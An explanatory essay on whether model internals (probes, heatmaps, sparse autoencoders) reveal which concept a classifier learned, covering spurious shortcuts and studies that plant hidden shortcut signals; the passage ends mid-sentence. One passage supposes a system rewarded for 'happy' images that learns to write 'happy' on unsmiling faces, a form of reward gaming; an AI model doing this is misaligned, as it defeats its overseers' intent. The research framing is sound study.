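# Model internals as evidence about which concept a classifier computes

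## How can a classifier's data fail to settle which concept it learned?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. For example, it might label a photograph "cow" or "camel", or an X-ray "healthy" or "diseased". Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rule they use. Instead, developers label examples and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels, then test it on further examples. A high score shows that the network has found a rule that fits the examples, but this may not be the rule the developers intended. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether they can identify the rule by examining the inside of the network as well as its outputs.

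In the standard example, developers have a collection of pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. They label the cows 1 and the camels 0. There are four possible combinations of animal and ground, but the collection contains only two.

| Picture | In the data? | Output of the rule "cow" | Output of the rule "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | 1 | 1 |
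| Camel on sand | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | No | 1 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | No | 0 | 1 |

The rules "cow" and "grass" give the same label to every picture in the data. (Every picture contains an animal, so "grass" here is equivalent to "animal on grass".) The data determine a rule's output in two rows of the table and leave it open in the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit: "cow", "grass", "cow and grass", and "cow or grass". If a third property also matches the label, such as whether the sky is blue or white, the data cover two of eight combinations, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit.

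More photographs of the same kind do not help settle which concept the classifier learned. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) consider all the functions whose expected error on the source of the data is at most a small ε. Any two of these functions give nearly identical predictions on fresh samples from that source, so a held-out test set gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In their version of the example, the label of a single picture, a cow in the desert, is enough to decide between "cow" and "grass". A third candidate, "cow or grass", also gives 1 for that picture, and ruling it out takes a labeled picture of a camel on grass.

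The label on the desert picture shows which concept the developers meant. Finding out which concept a particular network learned does not require the label, because anyone with access to the network can run it on the picture and see whether it returns 1 or 0. Ambiguous labels are therefore only part of the difficulty. The problem is harder when the available inputs (those, labelled or not, on which someone can test the classifier) include no such picture. This hardly ever happens with cows, but it can happen when the decisive case is dangerous or impossible to stage, or when nobody has thought of the rival concept and so nobody knows which picture to look for.

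### Three situations in which outputs agree

Cow and grass illustrate agreement on available inputs, where two concepts give the same output on every input anyone can check but differ on some other possible input. The classifier's behaviour on that other input would show which concept it learned, but nobody can run that test, so evidence from inside the network would serve as a substitute.

Agreement on all possible inputs is a stronger condition. Here two procedures compute the same function everywhere and differ only in how they compute it. Arithmetic on a finite set of numbers supplies clean cases, because one can list every input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after division by 59. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs. The networks typically place the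 numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. Some networks then add the two angles and read off the sum, much as one reads a clock. Others take the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through this point depends only on a + b, so the network can recover the sum from the line without adding any angles. Zhong and colleagues call the two procedures Clock and Pizza, which is named for the way it sorts midpoints into slices. For each candidate answer c, Clock produces the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. With an odd modulus such as 59, this factor is never zero, so both exact formulas give the right answer the highest score for every pair. Trained networks follow the formulas only approximately,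 and Pizza is more likely to err when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, because the factor is then small.

Someone who could read the scores as well as the final answers could tell Clock from Pizza without examining the network's internals. So whether two networks agree on all possible inputs depends on whether the scores count as part of the output.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the image it produces over the whole grid of positions is a complete record of its behaviour on that grid. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by gradient descent, the conventional method, to reproduce the first one's image. Each internal unit's output can also be plotted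 as an image, and these images differ radically between the two networks. In the evolved network they look like parts of an orderly construction, while in the trained network the information about a single regularity is scattered across disconnected pieces. Varying the connection weights also produces far more coherent variations on the skull in the evolved network than in the trained one. Whether such a difference could ever amount to a difference in concept is a philosophical question that further input-output tests cannot help answer.

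In the remaining situation, a single model reaches the same output by different mechanisms on different inputs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an older type of image classifier, without a neural network, that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. For each picture they computed a heatmap, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels. They then grouped similar heatmaps and found four strategies. On some pictures the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and on others to hurdles and similar surroundings. On the rest it responded to a line of text naming the photograph's source, with one strategy for upright pictures and another for wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried this kind of text. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the text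 onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The question of which concept this classifier computes has several answers, so it is more sensible to ask whether a particular "horse" output came from a horse. This matters more when the input is a security camera feed and the output is "nothing missing", because tampering with the camera can produce the same output as an untouched vault.

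The situations can also combine. A network might use the animal when it is large in the frame and the ground when the animal is small, and still label every available picture correctly.

### Where the problem arose

Two lines of research arrived at the problem separately. The older one belongs to machine learning and concerns spurious features, also called shortcuts: properties that predict the label in the data without being part of the intended concept. *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018)

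 documented the effect in real photographs: image-recognition systems detected and labelled cows correctly in alpine pastures, and missed or mislabelled them on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned cows and camels into a thought experiment, in which a network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. On their account a correlation is spurious when one does not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another, the shifting figure gives the background away, and they propose to train networks on whatever stays stable between such environments.

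That remedy works only if the correlation varies. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures such correlations with the spurious ratio, the share of the data on which the intended rule and the shortcut give the same output. At 0.5, the shortcut has no predictive value. At 0.9, a network that relies on the ground gets one picture in ten wrong. At 1, it gets none wrong in any environment, as in the table above.

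Lee and colleagues cite a less artificial example from medicine, a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain as treatment. A network trained on these images can learn to detect drains, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Their method trains several output stages on one network so that they all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used. It then uses a few new labels to choose among them. In tests where the concepts were completely correlated in the labelled training data, the method did better with four new labels than two rival methods did with 128. However, it depends on having unlabelled inputs to which the concepts assign different labels.

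The other line of research began with the goals of AI systems. Stuart Armstrong asked what should happen to a concept when the world changes and the features that usually identify it no longer occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, calls this breakdown model splintering. Its example is death, which people once defined as the stopping of the heart because that went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Heart surgery can stop the heart without causing the other two, so a police robot using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

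In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described a version with pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on the image, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". If a system is rewarded for "happy" images and later gains the ability to change the text, it can write "happy" on unsmiling faces. Armstrong wants such a system to notice that expression and text no longer match, and to generate both hypotheses about what its reward was for.

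The available inputs are used to test rival concepts, but they also determine which rivals there is reason to consider. Armstrong's answer to AXRP used images of two digits, one above the other, that were always both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any fragment, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is also enough to classify the image. Armstrong counts hundreds of usable features. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits give different classifications and need to be considered separately. The same is true of left and right features if the images include digits with mismatched halves.

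In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably invented story about a military network that was meant to find tanks but learned the weather instead. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly, but not unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Their software then produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels. The pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most showed that one relied on brightness and the other on tanks. The post does not explain how the software works, so it is better evidence that the labels were ambiguous than that the software can resolve such ambiguity.

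### What researchers can observe inside a network

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier units, applies a fixed function to it and passes on the result. The units' results for a given input are the network's activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record and overwrite all of its activations for any input, but someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't do either.

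A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a network may not have separate units for grass and cows. Researchers therefore also look for directions that correspond to features. If a layer has 500 units, its activations on one picture are 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. "Grass" might correspond to a direction in that space, with pictures that contain more grass lying further along it.

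Researchers often use two tools to find features. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a given property, such as the presence of grass, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, so researchers don't need to name the properties in advance.

Features describe what a network represents. The mechanism behind an output is the internal causal process that leads from the input to that output. A circuit is a part of the network, with its connections, that produces a given behaviour. To test whether a part matters, researchers ablate it (remove or neutralise it, for instance by setting its activations to zero) and observe how the output changes. If ablating a grass direction stops the network from recognising cows on grass, that is a reason to suspect the shortcut.

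Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the network's behaviour in relation to it, though they note that usage in the field is inconsistent. The looser sense, in which a feature is anything the network represents, is useful because it leaves open whether the network uses that feature.

### Why internals might help, and two doubts

Examining a model's internals could help because models with the same outputs can differ internally. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the results of a finite set of output tests on a language model fit more than one hypothesis, and that records of internal states could rule some out, provided that the hypotheses involve systematically different internal computations.

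Experiments on small networks show that such differences exist. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units in each network that carried the answer. They replaced the group's activations with those from a different string and checked whether the output changed to match that string. For this to succeed at least 90% of the time, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

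They also constructed two noisy networks, one with internal loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at the moment of response, so no number of input-output trials at that moment can help tell them apart. Recording one interior unit brings the expected odds in favor of the correct network to 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

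These results show that internal evidence can succeed where outputs yield nothing, but not that it reveals concepts. All 30 networks track odd and even, however many units they use to do so. For the cow classifier, a researcher would have to find an internal difference that is relevant to the cow in the desert, among many that are not.

A network may not use everything researchers find in it. One that classifies animals entirely by shape may still represent grass, because grass is prominent in the pictures and nothing in training removed it. A probe would find that representation. Barez and colleagues report the same concern about sparse autoencoders, many of whose features may have no causal role or may be artefacts of the method.

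The other doubt is whether the findings have only one interpretation. Researchers have found a direction in language models that makes them more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be one of several structures that represent refusal. Even a well-understood mechanism can be described in two ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network and found the same scheme in both. Each cluster of units favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, about four apart in one cluster, and the clusters' contributions combine to single out the sum. The paper identifies this as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result on recovering a number from its remainders. The networks therefore share an algorithm at this abstract level, even though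 they run different ones when described in terms of angles and midpoints. Similarly, one researcher might describe a direction in a cow classifier as "grass" and another as "green texture", and both descriptions could fit every activation either has recorded.

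## Does finding a feature inside a model show that the model uses it?

Even if a probe can predict from the cow classifier's activations whether a picture contains grass, the classifier may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting something other than grass.

### How a probe works

A linear probe takes the activations of one layer, written as a list of numbers h, and computes the probability that a property z is present:

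p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The list w has one weight for each activation, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts this sum, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe outputs "yes" when a picture's activations lie far enough along it.

To train a grass probe, the researcher runs the classifier on pictures labelled "grass" or "no grass", stores the activations, and adjusts the probe's w and b until the average of −log p(correct label) is as small as possible. The classifier does not change. The probe's score is usually its accuracy on pictures not used in training.

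In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks what a probe's score should be compared with. One baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Another is the probe's accuracy on a network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They got 97.8% accuracy from the trained model and 95.7% from a version whose upper layers had random weights.

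A flexible probe may also memorise its labels. To check for this, researchers use a control task, which assigns each word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. According to Belinkov, linear probes tend to do much worse on control tasks than on real ones, as they should, while more complex probes often do well on both. In one of Voita and Titov's tests, on the model's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real parts of speech.

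### Measuring how easily a property can be extracted

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on a type of probe and a way to train it. The sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on that block. The probe's predictions then serve to compress the next block: a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. With K possible labels, t₁ of them in the first block and S blocks in all, the total is

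L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Encoding whether each of 1,000 pictures contains grass takes 1,000 bits without a probe if half of them do. If a probe trained on the first 100 pictures gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of the others, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If that probability is only 0.8, the total is about 390 bits, even though the probe still labels all 900 pictures correctly. Researchers often report the compression, which is the length without the probe divided by the length with the probe. It is 8.8 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

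A short description means that the probe needs few examples to become both accurate and confident. In the test where the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real parts of speech, the random tags took 302 kilobits to describe and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at that layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but the real tags had the shorter description in all ten.

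### Does ease of extraction predict use?

After fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". It was relying on the overlap of words, although probes could recover who did what to whom from its activations with more than 90% accuracy. This led Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) to ask, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, why a model would rely on the weaker of two features when it represents both. They proposed that the outcome can be predicted from how easily each feature can be extracted before fine-tuning and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut.

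They measure relative extractability as the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the intended feature, so a ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. The evidence is the share of training examples that have the shortcut without the intended feature, such as camels on grass labelled 0 in the cow case. When this share is zero, the data are fully ambiguous.

The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers and a small network trained from scratch. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. In one version, the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, and the network stopped making shortcut errors once 0.1% of its examples contradicted the shortcut. In another version, the intended feature was whether the first number equaled the last. Its description length was about 398 kilobits for 200,000 labels,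 twice the length of the uncompressed labels, because probes trained on the early blocks overfitted. The network kept making errors even when a large part of the data contradicted the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. For example, the intended feature might be subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut a word such as "often" at the start of the sentence. For each pair, they found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5 (−1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites). When the intended feature was easier to extract, models adopted it even on fully ambiguous data.

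The study by Lovering and colleagues is the best evidence that measurements made before fine-tuning can predict which of two concepts a classifier will learn, but it is less useful for examining a finished classifier. The researchers retrained the whole model to detect each feature and measured how quickly it learned, rather than reading the features from frozen activations. In the language experiments, both measurements also required sentences with the shortcut alone. Someone who has examples that separate the two concepts, such as pictures of camels on grass, can show them to the finished classifier and look at its output. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not establish that models rely on a feature because it is easy to extract.

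Later tests partly supported the rule. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with rewards instead of labels. The model was rewarded for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively if it did not. When the training data did not distinguish the intended feature from the shortcut at all, models earned more reward on prompts that did if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. In three tasks, ordered from easier to harder extraction, the share of examples contradicting the shortcut needed for high reward on shortcut-only prompts rose from 1% to 5% to 50%. On prompts with only the intended feature, more evidence against the shortcut did not reliably help in most tasks. The researchers discarded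 runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature. Both studies used models far smaller than today's and considered one shortcut at a time, so how well the rule works for large models with many candidate features remains open.

*MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports a more discouraging result for retrievers, which turn documents and queries into lists of numbers, called representations, and match them. The study trained 25 retrievers that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. How easily a person's gender could be extracted from a retriever's representations generally correlated weakly with its performance on standard benchmarks, but strongly with its performance on questions whose answers depend on gender. Removing gender from the representations lowered performance on those questions by about five points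 and did not affect performance on neutral questions, so the retrievers used gender where it was relevant. They also did better on questions about one sex than the other, but that gap remained after the removal, so it would be wrong to blame the gap on gender information just because that information was easy to extract.

### Features that are present but unused

A model can represent a feature long before it uses that feature to generalise, so when testing which of two features a model relies on, it helps to establish first that it represents both. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested representation and reliance separately in the language model RoBERTa. The researchers trained 12 versions on between one million and one billion words, and added the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. Unambiguous tasks showed that even models with little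 training represented the grammatical features. The researchers then used 20 ambiguous tasks, each of which paired a grammatical feature with a superficial one. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". On these tasks, the models with little training followed the superficial features, and only the public version adopted the grammatical rule with some regularity.

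A classifier can also rely on a shortcut while still representing the intended feature well. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. An ordinary classifier reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, using data with all four combinations in equal numbers, and accuracy on the worst combination rose to 91.1%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have carried the information about the bird, and the original last layer had given it too little weight.

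Much of that information predated the training on Waterbirds, since a network trained only on general photographs reached 88.2% in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that learning a shortcut left the bird feature intact, but it is weaker evidence about whether shortcut training creates such features. A second classifier, trained with a method designed to resist shortcuts, scored 90.6% on the worst combination without any retraining and 90% after it. The original classifier relied on the background far more than this one did. A bird probe would not have told them apart, because the bird was about equally easy to read from both.

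Probing for a shortcut can make a model look more biased when it actually relies on the shortcut less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same task as in the BERT example about the lawyer and the judge. Debiasing methods train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then use its predictions to steer the main model towards examples that the shortcut doesn't explain. With one such method, accuracy on pairs where overlapping words suggest the wrong answer rose from 38.9% to 75.3%. But a probe for word overlap also did better on the debiased model, with its compression increasing from 3.2 to 4.8.

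In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, the shortcut tended to be easier to extract from models that resisted it better. In the seventh, the correlation was negative. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and some are weak. On one dataset, two debiasing methods improved behaviour without making overlap easier to extract. Since there is no dependable rule in either direction, how well a probe extracts a shortcut does not directly show how much the model relies on it.

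These findings are compatible with those of Lovering and colleagues, because one set of measurements was taken before fine-tuning and the other after. Before fine-tuning, ease of extraction may indicate which feature the model will pick up first in training. After fine-tuning, a model may represent a shortcut clearly because it uses the shortcut, or perhaps because it has to detect the shortcut to discount it.

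Belinkov attributes the problem to the method's design. A researcher trains the classifier for one task and the probe for another, and once the activations are stored, the classifier's output plays no part in the probe's training or score. A probe can therefore show that activations correlate with a property, but not what later layers do with those activations. His review describes a direct demonstration in which researchers built training sets where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, yet probes still recovered it from the resulting models. In a comparable experiment with cows, researchers would train a classifier to separate cows from camels using only pictures taken on grass, and then find that a probe could tell grass from sand using the classifier's activations.

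### A probe's own data can be ambiguous

The grass probe may not even detect grass if a researcher trains it on the original collection. Those pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand, so the probe's labels fit "cow" as well as they fit "grass". The weights in the classifier's last layer already separate the two kinds of picture perfectly, so on these pictures they work equally well as a cow probe or a grass probe, whichever concept the classifier learned.

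A probe trained to detect grass might track the animal instead. Suppose two activations record the animal and the ground, with cows on grass at (2, 1) and camels on sand at (−2, −1). A probe that used only the second number would put every picture at a distance of 1 from its boundary, while a probe with weights (2, 1) puts every picture at a distance of √5, or about 2.24. Training that maximises the distance to the nearest example will produce the second probe. For a camel on grass, at (−2, 1), this probe computes 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3, which means "no grass". For a cow on sand it computes +3, which means "grass", so its output follows the animal in both of the pairings missing from training.

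A few counterexamples may not solve the problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can mix in another feature even when the intended one is sufficient for perfect accuracy. The proof assumes favourable conditions, in which the activations divide neatly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, and the concept's part alone separates the probe's labels. Suppose the best clean probe, which ignores the other part, has a boundary where the other feature also matches the label among the closest examples. Giving that feature a little weight moves all of these examples away from the boundary. Examples further off may move closer, but if the weight is small enough, they stay further away than the closest examples were. The mixed probe therefore has a wider margin, so training that seeks the widest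 margin will produce a mixed probe. Standard linear probes approach the same solution on separable data if trained long enough without a penalty on large weights.

In the cow example, suppose the researcher adds camels on lush grass at (−2, 6) and cows on bare sand at (2, −6). The number for the ground is now enough to classify all four kinds of picture, and a probe that relied on the animal alone would misclassify two of them. The widest-margin probe still gives the animal 1.25 times as much weight as the ground. It labels every training picture correctly but labels a camel on sparse grass at (−2, 1) "no grass".

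Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that something similar happens with real photographs. They probed a standard image network for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. After training an ordinary probe for an object, they collected pictures without the object in which the probe had wrongly detected it. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false alarms from other pictures without the object, so it never saw the object in training. The second probes still distinguished pictures with the object from pictures without it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

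The two probes for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity between an object's two probes comes from the design, because the first probe's mistakes supplied the second probe's training data. The accuracy figure is stronger evidence, because it shows how well a probe can do using only an object's surroundings. Images generated to activate the ordinary car probe contained road and vegetation.

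The ordinary probes were of some use. Moving activations along the dog direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly half the time for most unrelated classes. The researchers also trained probes on outlines marking the object in each picture, which reduced the influence of the background. The resulting car probe responded to shiny metal. Outlines can rule out the road as the thing a probe detects, but not the metal, because it is part of the car.

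### What a probe result supports

A successful, well-controlled probe is evidence that a simple rule can predict the property from this layer's activations, on inputs like those in the probe's data. Each control addresses a different weakness in that evidence. A failed probe supports less, because the network may encode the property in a way that a linear probe cannot read. The claim that the classifier computes "grass" needs further evidence.

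| Possible fault | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises its labels | A control task, or description length | Whether the probe detects a correlated property |
| An untrained network would score almost as well | The same probe on a network with random weights | Whether training made the network use the property |
| Another property matches the probe's labels | Probe data that balance every combination of the two properties | Other properties that nobody balanced |
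| The network represents the property without using it | A causal test, which changes the property in the activations and measures the effect on the output | Whether the change affected something else as well |

Equal numbers of positive and negative examples are not enough to balance the data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had equal numbers, and their probes still picked up surroundings. The grass probe needs cows and camels on both kinds of ground, including difficult cases near the probe's boundary. If the researcher adds camels on sparse grass at (−2, 1) and cows on patchy sand at (2, −1) to the numerical example, the widest-margin probe gives the animal no weight. However, the original collection lacks these combinations.

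A researcher could partly avoid this problem by training the grass probe on pictures of empty lawns and empty deserts, since the probe's data do not have to come from the classifier's task. Animals could not then explain the probe's success. The probe might still detect greenness instead of grass, and a direction found in empty landscapes might not work for pictures dominated by an animal. The probe would deserve more trust if it also worked on pictures of sheep or tractors on both kinds of ground.

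Causal tests test directly whether a model uses a feature, but many of them take the feature's direction from a probe, so errors in the probe affect the result. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. If a gender probe is trained on data in which gender and profession are correlated, its direction partly encodes profession. Removing that direction from the activations damages the profession feature and mixes gender into what is left, so a fair classifier becomes unfair. Its accuracy also falls, which a researcher could misread as proof that it had relied on gender. In the cow classifier, deleting a "grass" direction that partly encodes the animal could reduce accuracy even if the classifier had never used the ground. Researchers therefore need to train the probe on balanced data before running the causal test.

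All these controls also require the researcher to name the property in advance. Belinkov counts this among the method's basic limits, because researchers probe for properties they already expect to matter. For example, a probe for grass cannot reveal that the classifier was responding to the colour of the sky.

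## Can one find a shortcut without knowing of it beforehand?

Explanation methods might reveal a shortcut that no researcher has thought to probe for. They show which parts of an input, which training examples or which internal features affected an output, and a user may notice something unexpected among them. In a well-known success, heatmaps exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a line of text. But successes do not show how often the methods fail, because nobody counts the shortcuts that users overlook. To measure the failure rate, experimenters need classifiers with shortcuts that they know about but the users do not.

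### Planting a shortcut and hiding it from the user

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such classifiers for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added an artificial signal to the training images of only one class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age data, for example, the tag "MGH" appeared on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

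They then checked that each classifier relied on its signal. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the classifier had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the output switched to the class that had carried it in training. They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if its output switched more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used normal classifiers, whose output switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

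The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that influenced an output. Concept activation requires the user to supply examples of a concept, such as pictures with the tag. It then finds a direction for that concept in the activations and measures how much the output changes as the activations move along it. Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced an output.

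Heatmaps worked when the user already suspected the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. They used a similarity index on which unrelated images score close to 0 and scores above 0.75 count as highly similar. For bone-age classifiers that relied on the tag, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on tagged X-rays.

A user who does not know about the tag may look only at untagged X-rays, where the heatmaps gave no recognisable sign of the shortcut. With three of the methods, the heatmaps of shortcut and normal classifiers were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39). But separately trained classifiers may differ for many reasons other than a shortcut, and a user with a single classifier has nothing to compare it with.

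The heatmaps also raised false alarms. The normal classifiers had passed the test for not relying on the tag, but when they received tagged pictures, their heatmaps still resembled the ideal tag heatmap, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 on bone age and 0.73 to 0.81 on dog breeds. A heatmap that highlights the grass under a cow is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses grass.

All the heatmap methods performed poorly on blur, even when the experimenters knew it was there. One likely reason is that a heatmap can highlight the background but cannot show whether its content, colour or sharpness mattered. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it also missed the blur. When the user tested only legitimate medical concepts, its scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and normal classifiers. Training-point ranking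 brought up more pictures with the signal, but this helps only a user who knows which signal to look for and chooses an input that contains it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the shortcut classifier was 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median was 2 with concept activation and 3 with the other two methods.

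### Information that people cannot see

Later that year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) objected to the similarity scores. In a simulation, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. This is a serious problem for the scores, but the experiment with 200 people did not depend on them.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier, the detector, which receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. They used simple computer-generated shapes and three signals: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The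 score is the detector's accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

On one of the two datasets, the detector identified shortcut models from single heatmaps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy, depending on the signal. It did almost as well on pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing odd. On the other dataset, heatmaps gave 72% to 83% accuracy, and lists of influential training examples worked better, at 80% to 89%.

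So explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people fail to see. But this does not provide a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the detector learned from models that Cardozo and colleagues had labelled as relying on that same signal. It may also have learned to recognise some general effect of training on altered pictures. A harder test would use the detector on models whose shortcut was absent from its training.

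### Starting from the intended concept

Developers who don't know the shortcut usually still know what the classifier is supposed to respond to, so they can check whether it relies on anything else, such as grass or a watermark. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) does this with a box drawn around the object in each picture. The method deletes the picture's 196 patches one at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. If deleting patches outside the box lowers confidence more on average than deleting patches inside it, the classifier is probably using a shortcut.

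A box separates the intended object from everything else by position, so it cannot expose a shortcut located on the object itself. It also doesn't help with text, where the same word can be relevant to both concepts. In these cases, a researcher needs to separate features by what they represent, which requires a human-readable list of the features the model uses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

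A sparse autoencoder is one way to obtain such a list. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a direction that stands for one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input. The list b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. There are many more features than numbers in x, but training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any given input. It does so by minimising

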